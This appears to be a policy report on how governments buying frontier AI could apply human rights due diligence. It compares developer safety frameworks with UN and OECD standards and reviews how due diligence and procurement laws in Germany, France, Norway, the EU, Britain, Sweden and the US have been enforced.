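AI developers' safety frameworks and human rights due diligence differ in some of the harms they cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Only a minority cover harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. A thousand wrongly refused benefit claims would not cross a threshold in most frameworks, but a ministry ranking harms by severity should put them near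 the top. Even a good safety framework is therefore no substitute for human rights due diligence, and a vendor that cites one has not answered a question about harm to claimants.

The Guiding Principles give priority to severity, while the OECD's AI guidance ranks harm by severity and likelihood together. A company facing one rare but terrible risk and one common but milder risk should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. That requires a rough idea of the odds. Suppose a model could help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is one death a year if the annual chance is one in a million, and a thousand deaths a year if it is one in a thousand. Nobody has a record of past cases that would show which estimate is more accurate.

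Data are poor even on harm that is already happening. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a Partnership on AI study of 13 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study found that people know more than ever about how customers use the models, but don't know how common harm and serious incidents are.

A threshold avoids some of this difficulty because it is based on what a model can do, which a developer can test, rather than on how often someone will misuse it. But the developer's estimate of misuse still affects where it sets the threshold, because a company that thinks misuse is very unlikely will tolerate a more capable model. Developers set these thresholds themselves, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they differ on how to define levels of risk, how often to test, and how much margin to leave below a threshold.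 They also differ on the most drastic response, which might be deleting the model or only pausing its development.

Severity, by contrast, helps a company decide what to deal with first, but not when to stop. A buyer could combine severity with thresholds by asking the developer to justify each threshold in terms of how many people the harm would reach, how badly it would affect them, and whether they could recover. It could also ask for thresholds on harm to rights, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups of claimants.

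Both methods also have trouble with a product that changes after purchase. Even without replacing the model, the developer might connect it to web search and other tools that let it do more. The OECD recommends reviewing the risks whenever something significant changes, so due diligence at least gives the buyer grounds to ask for new results.

### What developers have assessed

Governments could follow the method much more easily if developers already published human rights assessments of their models, but there is little sign that they do. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers 200 technology companies. Of these, 77 had published AI principles, and 41 of those 77 had included respect for human rights. None showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI it developed, bought or used. Microsoft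 came closest, with an assessment it had commissioned of technology licensed to police forces and similar agencies. Companies that claimed to do assessments rarely disclosed which systems or groups of people they had covered. The benchmark depends on disclosure, so some companies may have done work that they keep private, but a buyer can't use an assessment it hasn't seen. The Alliance repeated the finding in *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026) and warned against relying on one-off assessments because AI changes quickly.

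Meta publishes a human rights report every year and ties it to the Guiding Principles. But its *Human rights report* (2026), which covers 2025, takes its priorities from a company-wide assessment made in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The eight priorities include privacy, free expression and children's interests. Meta reports separately on forced labour and trafficking in its supply chains. Four years is a long time to keep the same list when the company's AI has changed so much, especially as the UN human rights office calls for new assessments before major product launches.

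The head of Google's human rights policy team told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the team oversees due diligence and advises on products, including AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that its human rights programme manages impact assessments. Separately, Google (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind that reviews and approves the release of new models. These statements describe a process, but a ministry would also need to know what Google learned about a particular Gemini model and what it changed as a result.

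In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) answered a direct question about its human rights practices in military work by pointing to its usage policies, the principles it trains its models to follow, and three limits in its agreement with the US Department of War. The limits forbid mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. The letter mentions no human rights impact assessment, but it is only two pages long and covers one kind of customer, so it is weak evidence that no assessment exists. According to a copy of a job advertisement on a jobs site, OpenAI had at some point sought someone to set up regular human rights impact assessments of its models, which at least suggests that it saw a need for them.

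Amnesty sent questions to Anthropic on the same day. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published OpenAI's letter, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2026). On its website, Anthropic describes its risk assessments mainly through its safety framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy) and a newer compliance framework. It also trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a set of written principles for their behaviour. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic cite the Guiding Principles and human rights law in the constitution. A commentary from the University of Oxford (2026) suggests explicitly requiring any use in armed conflict to comply with the laws of war. Both proposals concern how the model should behave, and Anthropic could adopt them without assessing how its business affects data labellers or anyone else.

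*A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, an industry-wide study by the consultancy BSR, finds that many companies' systems for governing AI do not adequately integrate human rights principles. An agency could take its list of questions from a study like this, but would still need the answers for the model it wants to buy.

### Arguments for and against

The case for using due diligence anyway is partly practical. A procurement lawyer, a trade union and an AI safety researcher often describe the same problem in different words, and terms such as severity, leverage and remedy give them a shared vocabulary. The OECD's guidance links identifying harm to the EU AI Act's article on the riskiest general-purpose models, so a developer can reuse work it has done for European regulators. The duty also continues after the sale, which suits a product that keeps changing.

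A shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee shared concerns, however. TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, argues in *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the guidance fails to deliver on its potential for workers. A company could follow all six steps and still give very little thought to its data labellers. A government buyer can partly correct this by naming the people it wants the developer to consider.

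Amnesty International has a more basic objection. It compared popular generative AI tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, with human rights standards, using academic studies, press investigations and the companies' own documents. It concluded that AI products built by unlawfully collecting personal data from the web violate privacy by design, and it wants governments to prohibit them. If Amnesty is right, a ministry's due diligence could make a product that should be prohibited look acceptable.

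Due diligence allows this conclusion, since a company that causes harm must stop and a buyer can decide not to buy. Amnesty says mass scraping is a design choice and points to smaller, specialised models that don't depend on it. One of these might well be enough for summarising benefit files. But a government that fully accepted Amnesty's argument would probably buy few frontier models, if any. The argument also depends on the scraping being unlawful, which varies between countries and which courts have not settled.

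The method also assumes that the buyer is more careful than the supplier, but sometimes the buyer uses its leverage to try to remove safeguards. In February 2026, the US Department of War threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless the company dropped its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Alais (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and that the department blacklisted the company within a day.

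The Guiding Principles partly address this, because a company's responsibility to respect human rights does not depend on what its customers want. The OECD advises developers to consider turning away customers likely to misuse a system and withdrawing from places where they can't respect human rights. A developer should therefore carry out due diligence on the government too. That protects people only if the developer can afford to lose the contract and no competitor accepts the terms it refused.

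## How have due diligence laws been enforced?

Due diligence is mostly voluntary under the UN and OECD standards. Since 2017, France, Norway, Germany and the European Union have turned parts of it into law, and the United States has adopted a much harsher rule for imports from China's Xinjiang region. Lawmakers wrote these rules with farms, mines and factories in mind, not AI models. Their enforcement still offers lessons for a government buying AI, because contract terms also depend on enforcement.

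### Germany's Supply Chain Act

Germany's Supply Chain Act took effect on 1 January 2023 and now applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. Each company must analyse human rights risks and certain environmental risks, prevent or remedy harm, run a complaints procedure and keep records. The standard risk analysis covers only direct suppliers, but a company must look further down the chain when it has concrete signs of a violation there (Taylor Wessing, *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change*, 2026). If a German insurer rented a frontier model through a reseller, the developer would probably fall outside the standard analysis.

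The law covers about 5,200 companies, according to a government reply to the Left party (Deutscher Bundestag, *Position der Bundesregierung zum Lieferkettengesetz und zur Arbeitsweise des Bundesamtes für Wirtschaft*, 2025). More than half of them, 2,983, are foreign companies with a German branch, according to the cost estimate in the government's bill to amend the law (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, 2025).

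The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the German Supply Chain Act. It can investigate on its own initiative or after an application from someone whose rights a company may have violated. It can order a company to act and fine it up to €8 million, or up to 2% of yearly turnover if the company is very large. A large enough fine can also lead to exclusion from public contracts. Victims depend heavily on BAFA because, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *German Regulator Adjusts Enforcement Practice Regarding the German Supply Chain Act*, the law does not provide for private enforcement.

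The latest counts come from Deutscher Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), the government's July 2026 reply to questions from Green members of parliament. In 2024, BAFA made 851 checks on its own initiative and received 290 complaints, according to its annual report, which the Greens quote in their questions. From January 2025 to the end of May 2026, BAFA completed 717 checks and closed 14 proceedings over possible fines. The government did not say how those proceedings ended, so there may have been fewer than 14 fines. Of the 164 routine checks completed in the first five months of 2026, 14 found a breach.

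### The order to hold back

On 3 September 2025 the German cabinet approved the bill to amend the law. It would abolish the duty to report to BAFA, backdated to January 2023, but keep the due diligence duties. It would also remove nine of the thirteen offences for which BAFA can fine a company, according to *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, from Germany's chamber of auditors (WPK). BAFA could still fine a company for failing to prevent a human rights risk, failing to remedy it, failing to draw up or carry out a plan for doing so, or having no complaints procedure. Under the bill, BAFA should impose fines only after it has tried other ways of dealing with the company.

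Failing to analyse risks would no longer be an offence in itself. This would weaken the remaining duties, because a company that never looks for abuses will find few to prevent. An AI contract would have the same flaw if it included penalties for ignoring a dangerous test result but none for skipping the test.

The government estimates that abolishing the reports would save companies €4.1 million a year, or roughly €800 each. In Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg*, 17 trade associations complain that the bill gives companies no noticeable relief because they would still have to carry out due diligence and keep records. The associations want the whole law suspended.

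The government relaxed enforcement before parliament had amended the law. On 26 September 2025 the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed BAFA to stop reviewing company reports and to limit fines to serious allegations. BAFA closed its online reporting form and told companies in a notice, *Reporting obligation*, that the amendment would probably take effect in early 2026. The new practice also covered pending cases, which Jones Day considers rather bold by the standards of German politics and law.

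Parliament debated the bill for the first time on 16 January 2026 and sent it to committee. It had not voted on the bill by 19 August, according to *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, an investigation by the public broadcaster ZDF. The original law therefore remained in force while BAFA followed instructions based on a bill that might never pass.

BAFA has also lost many of the people who did the checking. In the first half of 2024, about 96 people worked on the law. In its July 2026 reply, the government put the figure at 40, out of 101 budgeted posts. It said BAFA had temporarily assigned 43 others to different work, including 19 who were handling subsidies for electric cars. ZDFheute reports on an internal letter in which the economics ministry welcomed the use of supply chain staff elsewhere. The government maintains that BAFA fully meets its legal obligations.

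BAFA has cut back on new checks, but the rate of completed checks barely fell because the remaining staff were working through old cases. It finished about 43 a month in the first nine months of 2025 and about 41 a month over the next eight. It had expected to make about 1,100 routine checks in 2025 but opened only 308. From January to May 2026 it started 13 checks on its own initiative, all prompted by tips. The two ministries had not agreed on a plan for that year's routine checks.

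People who say a company has violated their rights also have to wait. BAFA received 137 applications between January and 25 June 2026 and opened 85 checks in response. In that time it finished three application cases, giving one company official comments, rejecting one application as unfounded and discontinuing the third case.

Van Rinsum (2026) reports in *Reformpaket der Koalition*, an article in the newspaper taz, that Germany's governing parties agreed in July 2026 to adopt the EU's weakened due diligence directive without adding stricter national rules. The government estimated in 2025 that a directive with these thresholds would cover about 150 companies based in Germany. The bill's cost table implies that the current law covers about 2,200, so more than nine in ten would no longer be covered.

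Lawyers disagree about whether Germany can do this. The law firm Taylor Wessing reads the directive as barring national rules stricter than the EU minimum in future. Lisa Pitz, a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), argues in a statement to parliament that EU and international law generally forbid a state to lower its existing level of human rights protection. She expects that the government may have to defend its measures before the EU courts and a UN committee (Pitz 2026, *Stellungnahme zum 16. Bericht der Bundesregierung über ihre Menschenrechtspolitik*).

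### What workers gained

The law has nevertheless helped some people. *The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026), written for the campaign group Germanwatch and the Catholic aid organisation Misereor, collects examples. It draws on public sources, partners' internal reports, and 21 interviews held from July to December 2025 with experts from unions, associations, companies and civil society groups.

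Workers have made several specific gains under the German law. A haulage company that had not paid a lorry driver for four months refused a union advice service's request to pay, but paid immediately after the driver complained to its customers, which were subject to the law. In Turkey, a German retailer sued to overturn the official recognition of a union at its stores. After the union and its international partners threatened legal action under the German law, the retailer negotiated a collective agreement with significantly better pay for nearly 1,000 employees. In Costa Rica and Ecuador, complaints to German supermarket chains led one banana supplier to give workers back pay and another to stop using employment agencies.

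One German car parts maker found through its own risk analysis that temporary workers from Nepal had been paying recruitment fees, for instance for their flights. The company asked the workers how much they had paid and reimbursed them. It then rewrote the recruitment agency's contract to ban the fees, interviewed the next group before they left and after they arrived, and had an outside party review the results. These steps cover nearly the whole OECD process. An employee told Germanwatch that without the law the company would probably not have noticed the fees so quickly.

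These cases are good evidence that the law can work but weak evidence of how often it does. Germanwatch wants to keep the law and Misereor has helped to bring complaints under it, so both have reason to look for successes. Many of the interviewees also work with affected people or advise companies on the law. The study doesn't compare these companies with similar ones that the law doesn't cover, and the companies often faced other pressures too. Lorry drivers at Gräfenhausen, for example, finally received their wages after BAFA intervened, but they had also gone on strike twice.

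Schufft acknowledges much of this. He or she does not claim that the study is a comprehensive assessment, and notes that scientific research on the law's effects is scarce and that prevention is difficult to prove, because nobody can observe a factory collapse that was prevented. An outsider could check the reports of back pay and a signed collective agreement, which makes them more convincing than general statements that companies take workers more seriously.

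The study also includes evidence that many companies do very little. The consultancy Systain reviewed company reports and found that almost half of companies had identified no risks in their own operations or among their direct suppliers, and more than 80% had found no violations. BAFA, by contrast, concluded that companies had implemented the law well or very well, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025). The two findings may be compatible, because BAFA's routine checks have concentrated on whether a company regularly analyses its risks and has a policy statement, and a company can meet both requirements without finding any risks or violations.

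Pitz regards the successes as exceptions, even though ECCHR has supported several complaints. Workers often don't know which German company buys what they make, because neither BAFA nor the companies have to publish the relevant lists. Those who find out may be unable to read the complaint form. Applicants must also identify themselves to BAFA, which deters people who fear reprisals. A Pakistani union complained about a German textile discounter after a supplier dismissed many of the union's members. BAFA cleared the discounter without hearing the workers.

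### France's duty of vigilance

France relies on courts instead of a regulator to enforce its 2017 duty of vigilance law. The law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a vigilance plan that maps the risks, describes preventive measures, provides a way to report risks, and explains how the company assesses its subsidiaries and suppliers and checks that the measures work. Parliament also included civil fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect because it found the obligations too vague to justify a penalty.

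Anyone with a sufficient interest, such as a union or an environmental group, can send a company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order it to comply. People who were harmed can separately sue for damages, but they have to show that the company's failure caused the harm.

The first judgment to order changes to a plan concerned La Poste, the state-owned postal group. The union SUD PTT sued in December 2021 after undocumented migrants were found working for subcontractors of the group's parcel companies. On 5 December 2023 the Paris Judicial Court ruled that La Poste's map of risks was too general to show which risks needed attention first. The court ordered La Poste to identify, analyse and rank its risks, base its checks of subcontractors on that ranking, consult unions on the alarm system, and monitor whether its measures worked.

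The judges would not decide what those measures should be. They refused to order the specific steps the union requested, including publishing a list of suppliers, and set no daily penalty for delay. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment on 17 June 2025, three and a half years after the union sued. La Poste had to write a better plan, but the judgment did not directly improve anyone's working conditions.

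In 2019, French and Ugandan groups brought the first lawsuit under the law, suing the oil company Total, now TotalEnergies, over a drilling project in Uganda and a pipeline through Tanzania. The parties spent two years arguing over which court should hear the case. In February 2023, the Paris court dismissed the case without deciding whether Total's vigilance plan was adequate, because the groups' demands had changed too much since their formal notice.

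These delays would make a similar law a poor way to control frontier AI, because customers might have switched to a newer model by the time a court found the developer's safety plan inadequate. A court order could still improve how the developer tests later models, if judges were willing to decide whether its methods were good enough.

### Norway's right to ask

Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, covers much smaller companies. It generally applies to a business that meets two of three tests: 50 full-time employees, sales of 70 million kroner (around $7 million) or assets of 35 million kroner. Covered businesses must carry out due diligence by the OECD's method and publish an account of it by 30 June each year. The Act also applies to foreign companies of that size if they sell in Norway and owe tax there.

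Anyone can also write to a company and ask how it deals with actual or possible harm, in general or for a particular product. The company normally has three weeks to reply. It can refuse if the request is too vague or clearly unreasonable, or if an answer would reveal trade secrets. But it can't use these grounds to withhold what it knows about actual harm to basic human rights.

The Norwegian Consumer Authority, which also polices misleading advertising, enforces the act. It can order a company to comply and set a fine that grows until the company does so. It can also penalise a company that repeatedly fails to publish an account of its due diligence or answer requests. These duties are easy to check, since an official can see within minutes whether a company's website has an account, but judging the quality of the due diligence takes much longer.

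A government could write the Norwegian act's right to request information into an AI contract. The vendor would have to answer written questions from the public by a deadline and couldn't withhold information about known harm as a trade secret. The act alone would be of limited use because its definition of the supply chain covers suppliers and other business partners that provide something to the company, but not what customers do with a product.

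### The European Union's directive

The European Union adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. The amending law, Directive (EU) 2026/470, raised the thresholds for EU companies from more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover to more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

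The amendments also weaken the sanctions. The 2024 version required each country to allow fines of at least 5% of a company's worldwide turnover in the most serious cases, but the new version caps them at 3%. The 2024 version gave victims an EU-wide right to compensation when a company's failure to prevent harm was intentional or negligent, while the amendments leave civil liability to each country's own law. A worker may therefore have a good claim in France and none in another member state, even if both countries have implemented the directive correctly.

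The directive improves on German law in one respect, by requiring companies to look beyond their direct suppliers, although Taylor Wessing notes that they can leave out areas where harm is unlikely and would not be serious. The amendments also limit the information that companies may demand from smaller business partners. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) discusses these limits in its recommendations to member states.

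The largest American developers would probably be covered. A company from outside the EU is covered if its turnover within the EU is more than €1.5 billion, regardless of how many employees it has. Google and Microsoft are far above that threshold. A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion would exceed it if more than 7.5% of those sales were to EU customers, and its maximum fine would be €600 million. A European developer such as Mistral would not be covered while it had 5,000 employees or fewer, however much it sold.

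A developer covered by the directive would have to examine its data labellers, chip suppliers and data centre builders, but it would not clearly have to examine what people do with its model. The directive applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". After the sale, that chain includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting for the company, not use by the customer. If a ministry used the model to wrongly refuse benefits, or a criminal used it to plan an attack, the harm would fall outside the chain.

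A lawyer could try to get around this by arguing that harm from a model's answers is harm from the developer's own operations, since frontier models usually run on computers that the developer owns or rents. On this view, the developer performs a service each time someone asks a question, rather than selling a product that leaves its control. The argument is plausible for a developer that runs its own chatbot, but weaker when a cloud provider runs the model for a government. Courts may also reject it because lawmakers deliberately left out customers' use of products, and accepting it would bring much of that use back under the law for online services.

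### The American import ban

The United States has taken a different approach to forced labour in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. Since June 2022, customs officers enforcing the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act have presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang is a product of forced labour. They presume the same of goods from companies on a government list, wherever in China those companies operate. Such goods can't enter the country unless the importer shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that they were made without forced labour.

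In Germany, BAFA or a complainant has to find out what went wrong in a company's supply chain, whereas in the United States the importer has to produce the evidence while its goods sit at the port. Importers usually try to show that none of their materials came from Xinjiang or from a listed company, for example by tracing the silicon in a solar panel back to the quarry. They rarely try to prove that a factory in Xinjiang treats its workers well, because independent inspectors can hardly work there.

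By August 2025, US customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments for review under the law, worth nearly $3.7 billion. Electronics, including solar panels, made up much of the value, and many shipments came from Malaysia, Vietnam or Thailand but contained Chinese components. The figures include shipments that customs later released, so they measure disruption to trade rather than the amount of forced labour found.

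Solar manufacturers responded by building supply chains without materials from Xinjiang. But some kept using Xinjiang materials in products for other countries, so cleaner American imports did not necessarily mean less forced labour overall. The European Union has adopted its own ban on products made with forced labour, which is due to apply from December 2027. Unlike the American law, it contains no presumption of forced labour, so the authorities generally have to prove their case.

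The American law works partly because it covers one region and a known list of companies, and because an importer can trace physical materials. No developer could prove in the same way that its model will never help anyone commit a serious crime. If a government presumed every model dangerous until the developer proved otherwise, it could not buy any. More realistically, an agency could presume only that the developer has not tested a model for a particular danger unless the vendor supplies test results for the version on offer.

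### What made companies act

In many of the German successes, someone complained about a specific abuse to a company that had leverage over the supplier. The complainant usually had support from a union or campaign group and could threaten to go to the regulator, BAFA. A haulage company could ignore a complaint from one driver but not from a large customer. The equivalent for AI would be a complaints channel at the government agency buying the system, because the agency can put more pressure on a vendor than a benefit claimant can.

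Routine checks have probably also helped, though the evidence is weaker. Madeleine Koalick, a consultant who advises companies on due diligence, told Germanwatch that BAFA's checks created a new kind of pressure inside companies and made ambitious measures possible. Many companies also appointed a human rights officer who reports directly to the board. These changes make it easier for a company to act on what it learns, but they aren't evidence that workers further down the supply chain are better off.

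The maximum fine seems to matter less than how soon a company expects to lose money. Germany can fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €200 million, but BAFA has closed very few fine proceedings. An American importer starts losing money the day customs holds its goods. The two laws differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of timing, but the comparison suggests that an agency should withhold acceptance or payment until the vendor delivers the required evidence. Claiming a penalty years later would put much less pressure on the vendor.

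Companies also respond to what they expect politicians to do. The experts Schufft interviewed reported that the long debate over weakening the German and EU laws had already slowed companies' due diligence work. Some companies had cut jobs and paused measures in their supply chains while the German duties were still fully in force.

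## What happened when governments wrote due diligence into their own contracts?

As a customer, a government can act faster than a regulator or a court because it can refuse to sign a contract or withhold payment. Several governments have tried to use that power to protect human rights, some by barring offending companies from public contracts and others by writing duties into the contracts. They have generally found it easier to draft these rules than to check whether suppliers follow them.

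### Germany's bar on fined companies

Under Section 22 of Germany's Supply Chain Act, public buyers should exclude a company for up to three years if it has been fined at least €175,000 for breaching the act and can no longer appeal. The buyer decides how long the exclusion lasts and can waive it in unusual cases, for instance if it would destroy the company, according to Freshfields' *Exclusion from the award of public contracts under the German Supply*. A buyer may also be able to terminate a contract the company has already won.

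A company can regain access early through "self-cleaning". It has to pay or promise compensation for the damage, cooperate fully with the investigation, and change its staff, organisation or technology to prevent another breach. This gives the company a commercial reason to provide remedy, which is often the weakest part of due diligence. An AI buyer could likewise readmit a developer only after it has compensated the people its model harmed.

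Exclusion is harder than the €175,000 figure suggests. *Lieferkettengesetz und öffentliche Auftragsvergabe* (Siedenberg 2021), a legal opinion for the campaign group Christliche Initiative Romero, compares the threshold for each offence with the largest fine available. The €175,000 threshold applies to failures to keep records or report, but the maximum fine for those failures is €100,000, so they can never lead to exclusion. For a poor risk analysis, exclusion requires a fine of €1.5 million, while the ordinary maximum is €500,000. Fines can exceed the ordinary maximum only in special cases, such as when a senior manager committed the breach.

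Section 22 also depends entirely on the regulator, BAFA, imposing fines. Since June 2022, public buyers have had to consult a national register of offences before awarding a contract, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company that ignored forced labour but was never fined looks the same in that register as one that prevented it. BAFA has closed few fine proceedings, and the government has not said whether any led to a fine above the threshold. German buyers can also exclude companies on older grounds, such as grave professional misconduct, but they have to prove the misconduct themselves.

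Before the act took effect, Freshfields predicted that the authorities would apply its sanctions forcefully, but so far they have not. Siedenberg doubted that Section 22 would achieve much even if it were properly enforced. German public bodies spend an estimated €360 billion a year, but few of the large companies covered by the act depend on them for business. An AI developer with millions of private customers may not depend on government business either.

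German buyers can also put due diligence requirements into their own tenders, even for companies too small to be covered by the act. Those requirements must be proportionate and relate to what the agency is buying. Siedenberg cites a procurement tribunal that rejected scoring bids on whether the whole supply chain was inside the EU, because this had too little to do with the purchase. On this reasoning, an agency could probably ask how a developer tested the model on offer, but would find it harder to demand test results for models it isn't buying.

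### Exclusion without a fine

Since its 2021 climate law, France has let public buyers exclude a company that is subject to the duty of vigilance but did not draw up a vigilance plan for the previous year. The buyer can do this without waiting for anyone to fine or sue the company, and can look for the plan on the company's website. But the buyer has to work out whether the company is large enough to need a plan, because the government publishes no official list of companies that do.

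Excluding companies that have no plan does little to screen out those whose plans are poor. La Poste had a plan, and it took years of litigation to establish that the plan was too general. Procurement officials with a few weeks to compare bids can't examine each plan that closely. An agency buying AI would face the same problem if it excluded only developers without a published safety framework, since most of the leading developers have one and would pass regardless of its quality.

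The European Union's due diligence directive is weaker still on this point. As adopted in 2024, it requires member states to let public buyers consider compliance when they score bids or set contract conditions. Buyers may also credit companies that follow the rules voluntarily. No buyer has to do either, and a busy official has little reason to take on the extra work.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets a buyer exclude a supplier if the buyer considers there is enough evidence of conduct that would be a modern slavery offence in Britain, wherever it took place. The buyer must also consider whether the problem is continuing or likely to recur. Unlike in Germany, exclusion does not depend on a fine, but a local council will rarely have staff who can investigate a foreign factory, and the supplier may sue if it thinks the council got the facts wrong.

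The act also lets a minister investigate a supplier once on behalf of all buyers and put it on a central debarment list. The first investigations, announced in February 2025, concerned seven organisations criticised by the inquiry into the fire at Grenfell Tower in London. The government later paused them to avoid interfering with the criminal investigation. A central list would suit frontier AI because many agencies buy models from the same few developers and would otherwise repeat one another's investigations. But a minister might hesitate to list even one developer, because doing so would remove a large part of the market.

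### The American trafficking clause

The US government has written a due diligence duty into its contracts. Its standard clause against human trafficking, strengthened in 2015, bans forced labour, passport confiscation, misleading job offers and recruitment fees charged to workers. Contractors must include the same ban in their subcontracts. For work or supplies from abroad worth more than $500,000, a threshold since raised for inflation, the contractor also needs a compliance plan. It must certify every year that it has carried out due diligence and either knows of no abuse or has dealt with what it found.

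The penalties are serious on paper, since the government can withhold payment, terminate the contract or exclude the company from future ones, but agencies have been weaker at checking compliance. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 11 contracts that used foreign workers in high-risk places. Agencies had specific procedures for monitoring trafficking on seven of the contracts. On the other four, officials focused on the goods and services being provided, such as building construction. GAO reported weaknesses in the Defense Department's oversight of contractors again in 2021.

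This is understandable, because a contract manager's main job is to get the building finished. An official managing an AI contract will likewise notice when the service goes down or an invoice is wrong, but may never ask whether the developer repeated its safety tests. Someone else should probably be given the time and authority to check.

The clause also exempts suppliers of standard commercial goods from the compliance plan and annual certificate, though they must still obey the ban. This makes sense for an office chair, which an agency could buy in any shop. An AI developer could argue for the same exemption for a model that anyone can use for a monthly fee, even though the model's most serious risks come from being so widely available. An AI clause should therefore base any exemption on the model's capabilities rather than on how many other customers it has.

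### British questionnaires and Swedish factory visits

Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement about slavery in their operations and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The requirement does not cover public bodies, although the central government has published its own statements since 2020.

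Under procurement guidance, British government departments should look for slavery risks before and during a contract. One of their main tools is an online questionnaire in which a supplier describes its policies and receives a score with suggestions for improvement. The questionnaire helps willing suppliers learn what to do, but it is a poor way to catch unwilling ones because suppliers choose their own answers.

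A risk review can at least show where to investigate further. In 2023 the British government published a review of more than 1,300 companies supplying medical products to the National Health Service. The review rated about a fifth of them as high-risk, though a high rating is not a finding of slavery.

Sweden's 21 regions, which run most of the country's health care, have gone further. In 2007 the research group Swedwatch reported child labour and dangerous conditions in the Pakistani workshops that made surgical instruments for Swedish hospitals. The regions then adopted a common code of conduct and contract terms that require suppliers to have procedures for finding and correcting abuses in their supply chains. The regions begin with written questions, ask for documents, and commission factory audits where the risk seems high. A supplier that fails these checks must draw up a plan and correct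 the problem, or risk losing the contract.

Swedwatch returned to the subject in 2015 and found better conditions in the factories that supplied the regions directly, but problems remained in the small workshops that did subcontracted work. These findings are reasonably good evidence because Swedwatch had exposed the original abuses and had no reason to flatter the regions. They also suggest that the buyers had less influence over subcontractors than over direct suppliers, which is worrying for an agency that has a reseller and a cloud provider between itself and the developer.

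The Swedish approach is affordable because the regions share the work and save expensive visits for the riskiest suppliers. Government agencies buying AI could similarly divide up the developers, with one agency studying each developer's evidence and giving its conclusions to the others.

### Electronics Watch

Electronics Watch, a non-profit founded in 2015, lets public buyers share the cost of monitoring electronics factories. Universities, cities and other public bodies pay a yearly fee and use its model contract terms. Their suppliers must help identify the factories where the equipment is made, and press those factories to allow monitoring and correct abuses.

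Local labour groups do most of the monitoring. They stay in contact with workers over long periods and interview them away from the factory so that managers can't listen. Workers can report a new problem when it arises and say afterwards whether the promised solution worked. This is closer to the continuous process in the UN Guiding Principles than a questionnaire is.

In Thailand, a local group working with Electronics Watch found that migrants from Myanmar had paid high recruitment fees for jobs at Cal-Comp, a large electronics manufacturer. Electronics Watch and its members pressed the company and its customers, and by 2020 Cal-Comp had agreed to compensate more than 10,000 workers. Very few government schemes have led to a remedy on that scale. However, it took several years and required persuading the private brands that bought most of the factory's output.

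The method could work almost unchanged for the people who label training data. Buyers could pay a labour group in Nairobi or Manila to stay in touch with these workers. Something similar might work inside an AI company, where engineers know which tests the company skipped, but they would need a safe way to tell the buyer.

### How defence contractors assessed their own security

US defence contracting is the closest technical comparison, because the buyer has to judge complicated work inside a company's own computer systems. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, requires companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow 110 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. At first, suppliers only had to attest that they were secure, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024).

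Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, which prompted an audit by the Defense Department's inspector general. The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports deficiencies at all nine, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication, unrepaired vulnerabilities and poor protection of data on removable media. The companies had agreed to take basic precautions against these problems. Nine companies are too few to give a reliable failure rate for the industry.

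The department then told its contracting officers to verify security. The rule applied only to contracts awarded or extended after 30 November 2020 (DoD OIG, *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, 2022), so a research contractor with a long existing contract could continue without the check. An AI contract should allow the buyer to add new safety requirements at fixed intervals, since testing methods may change several times before the contract expires.

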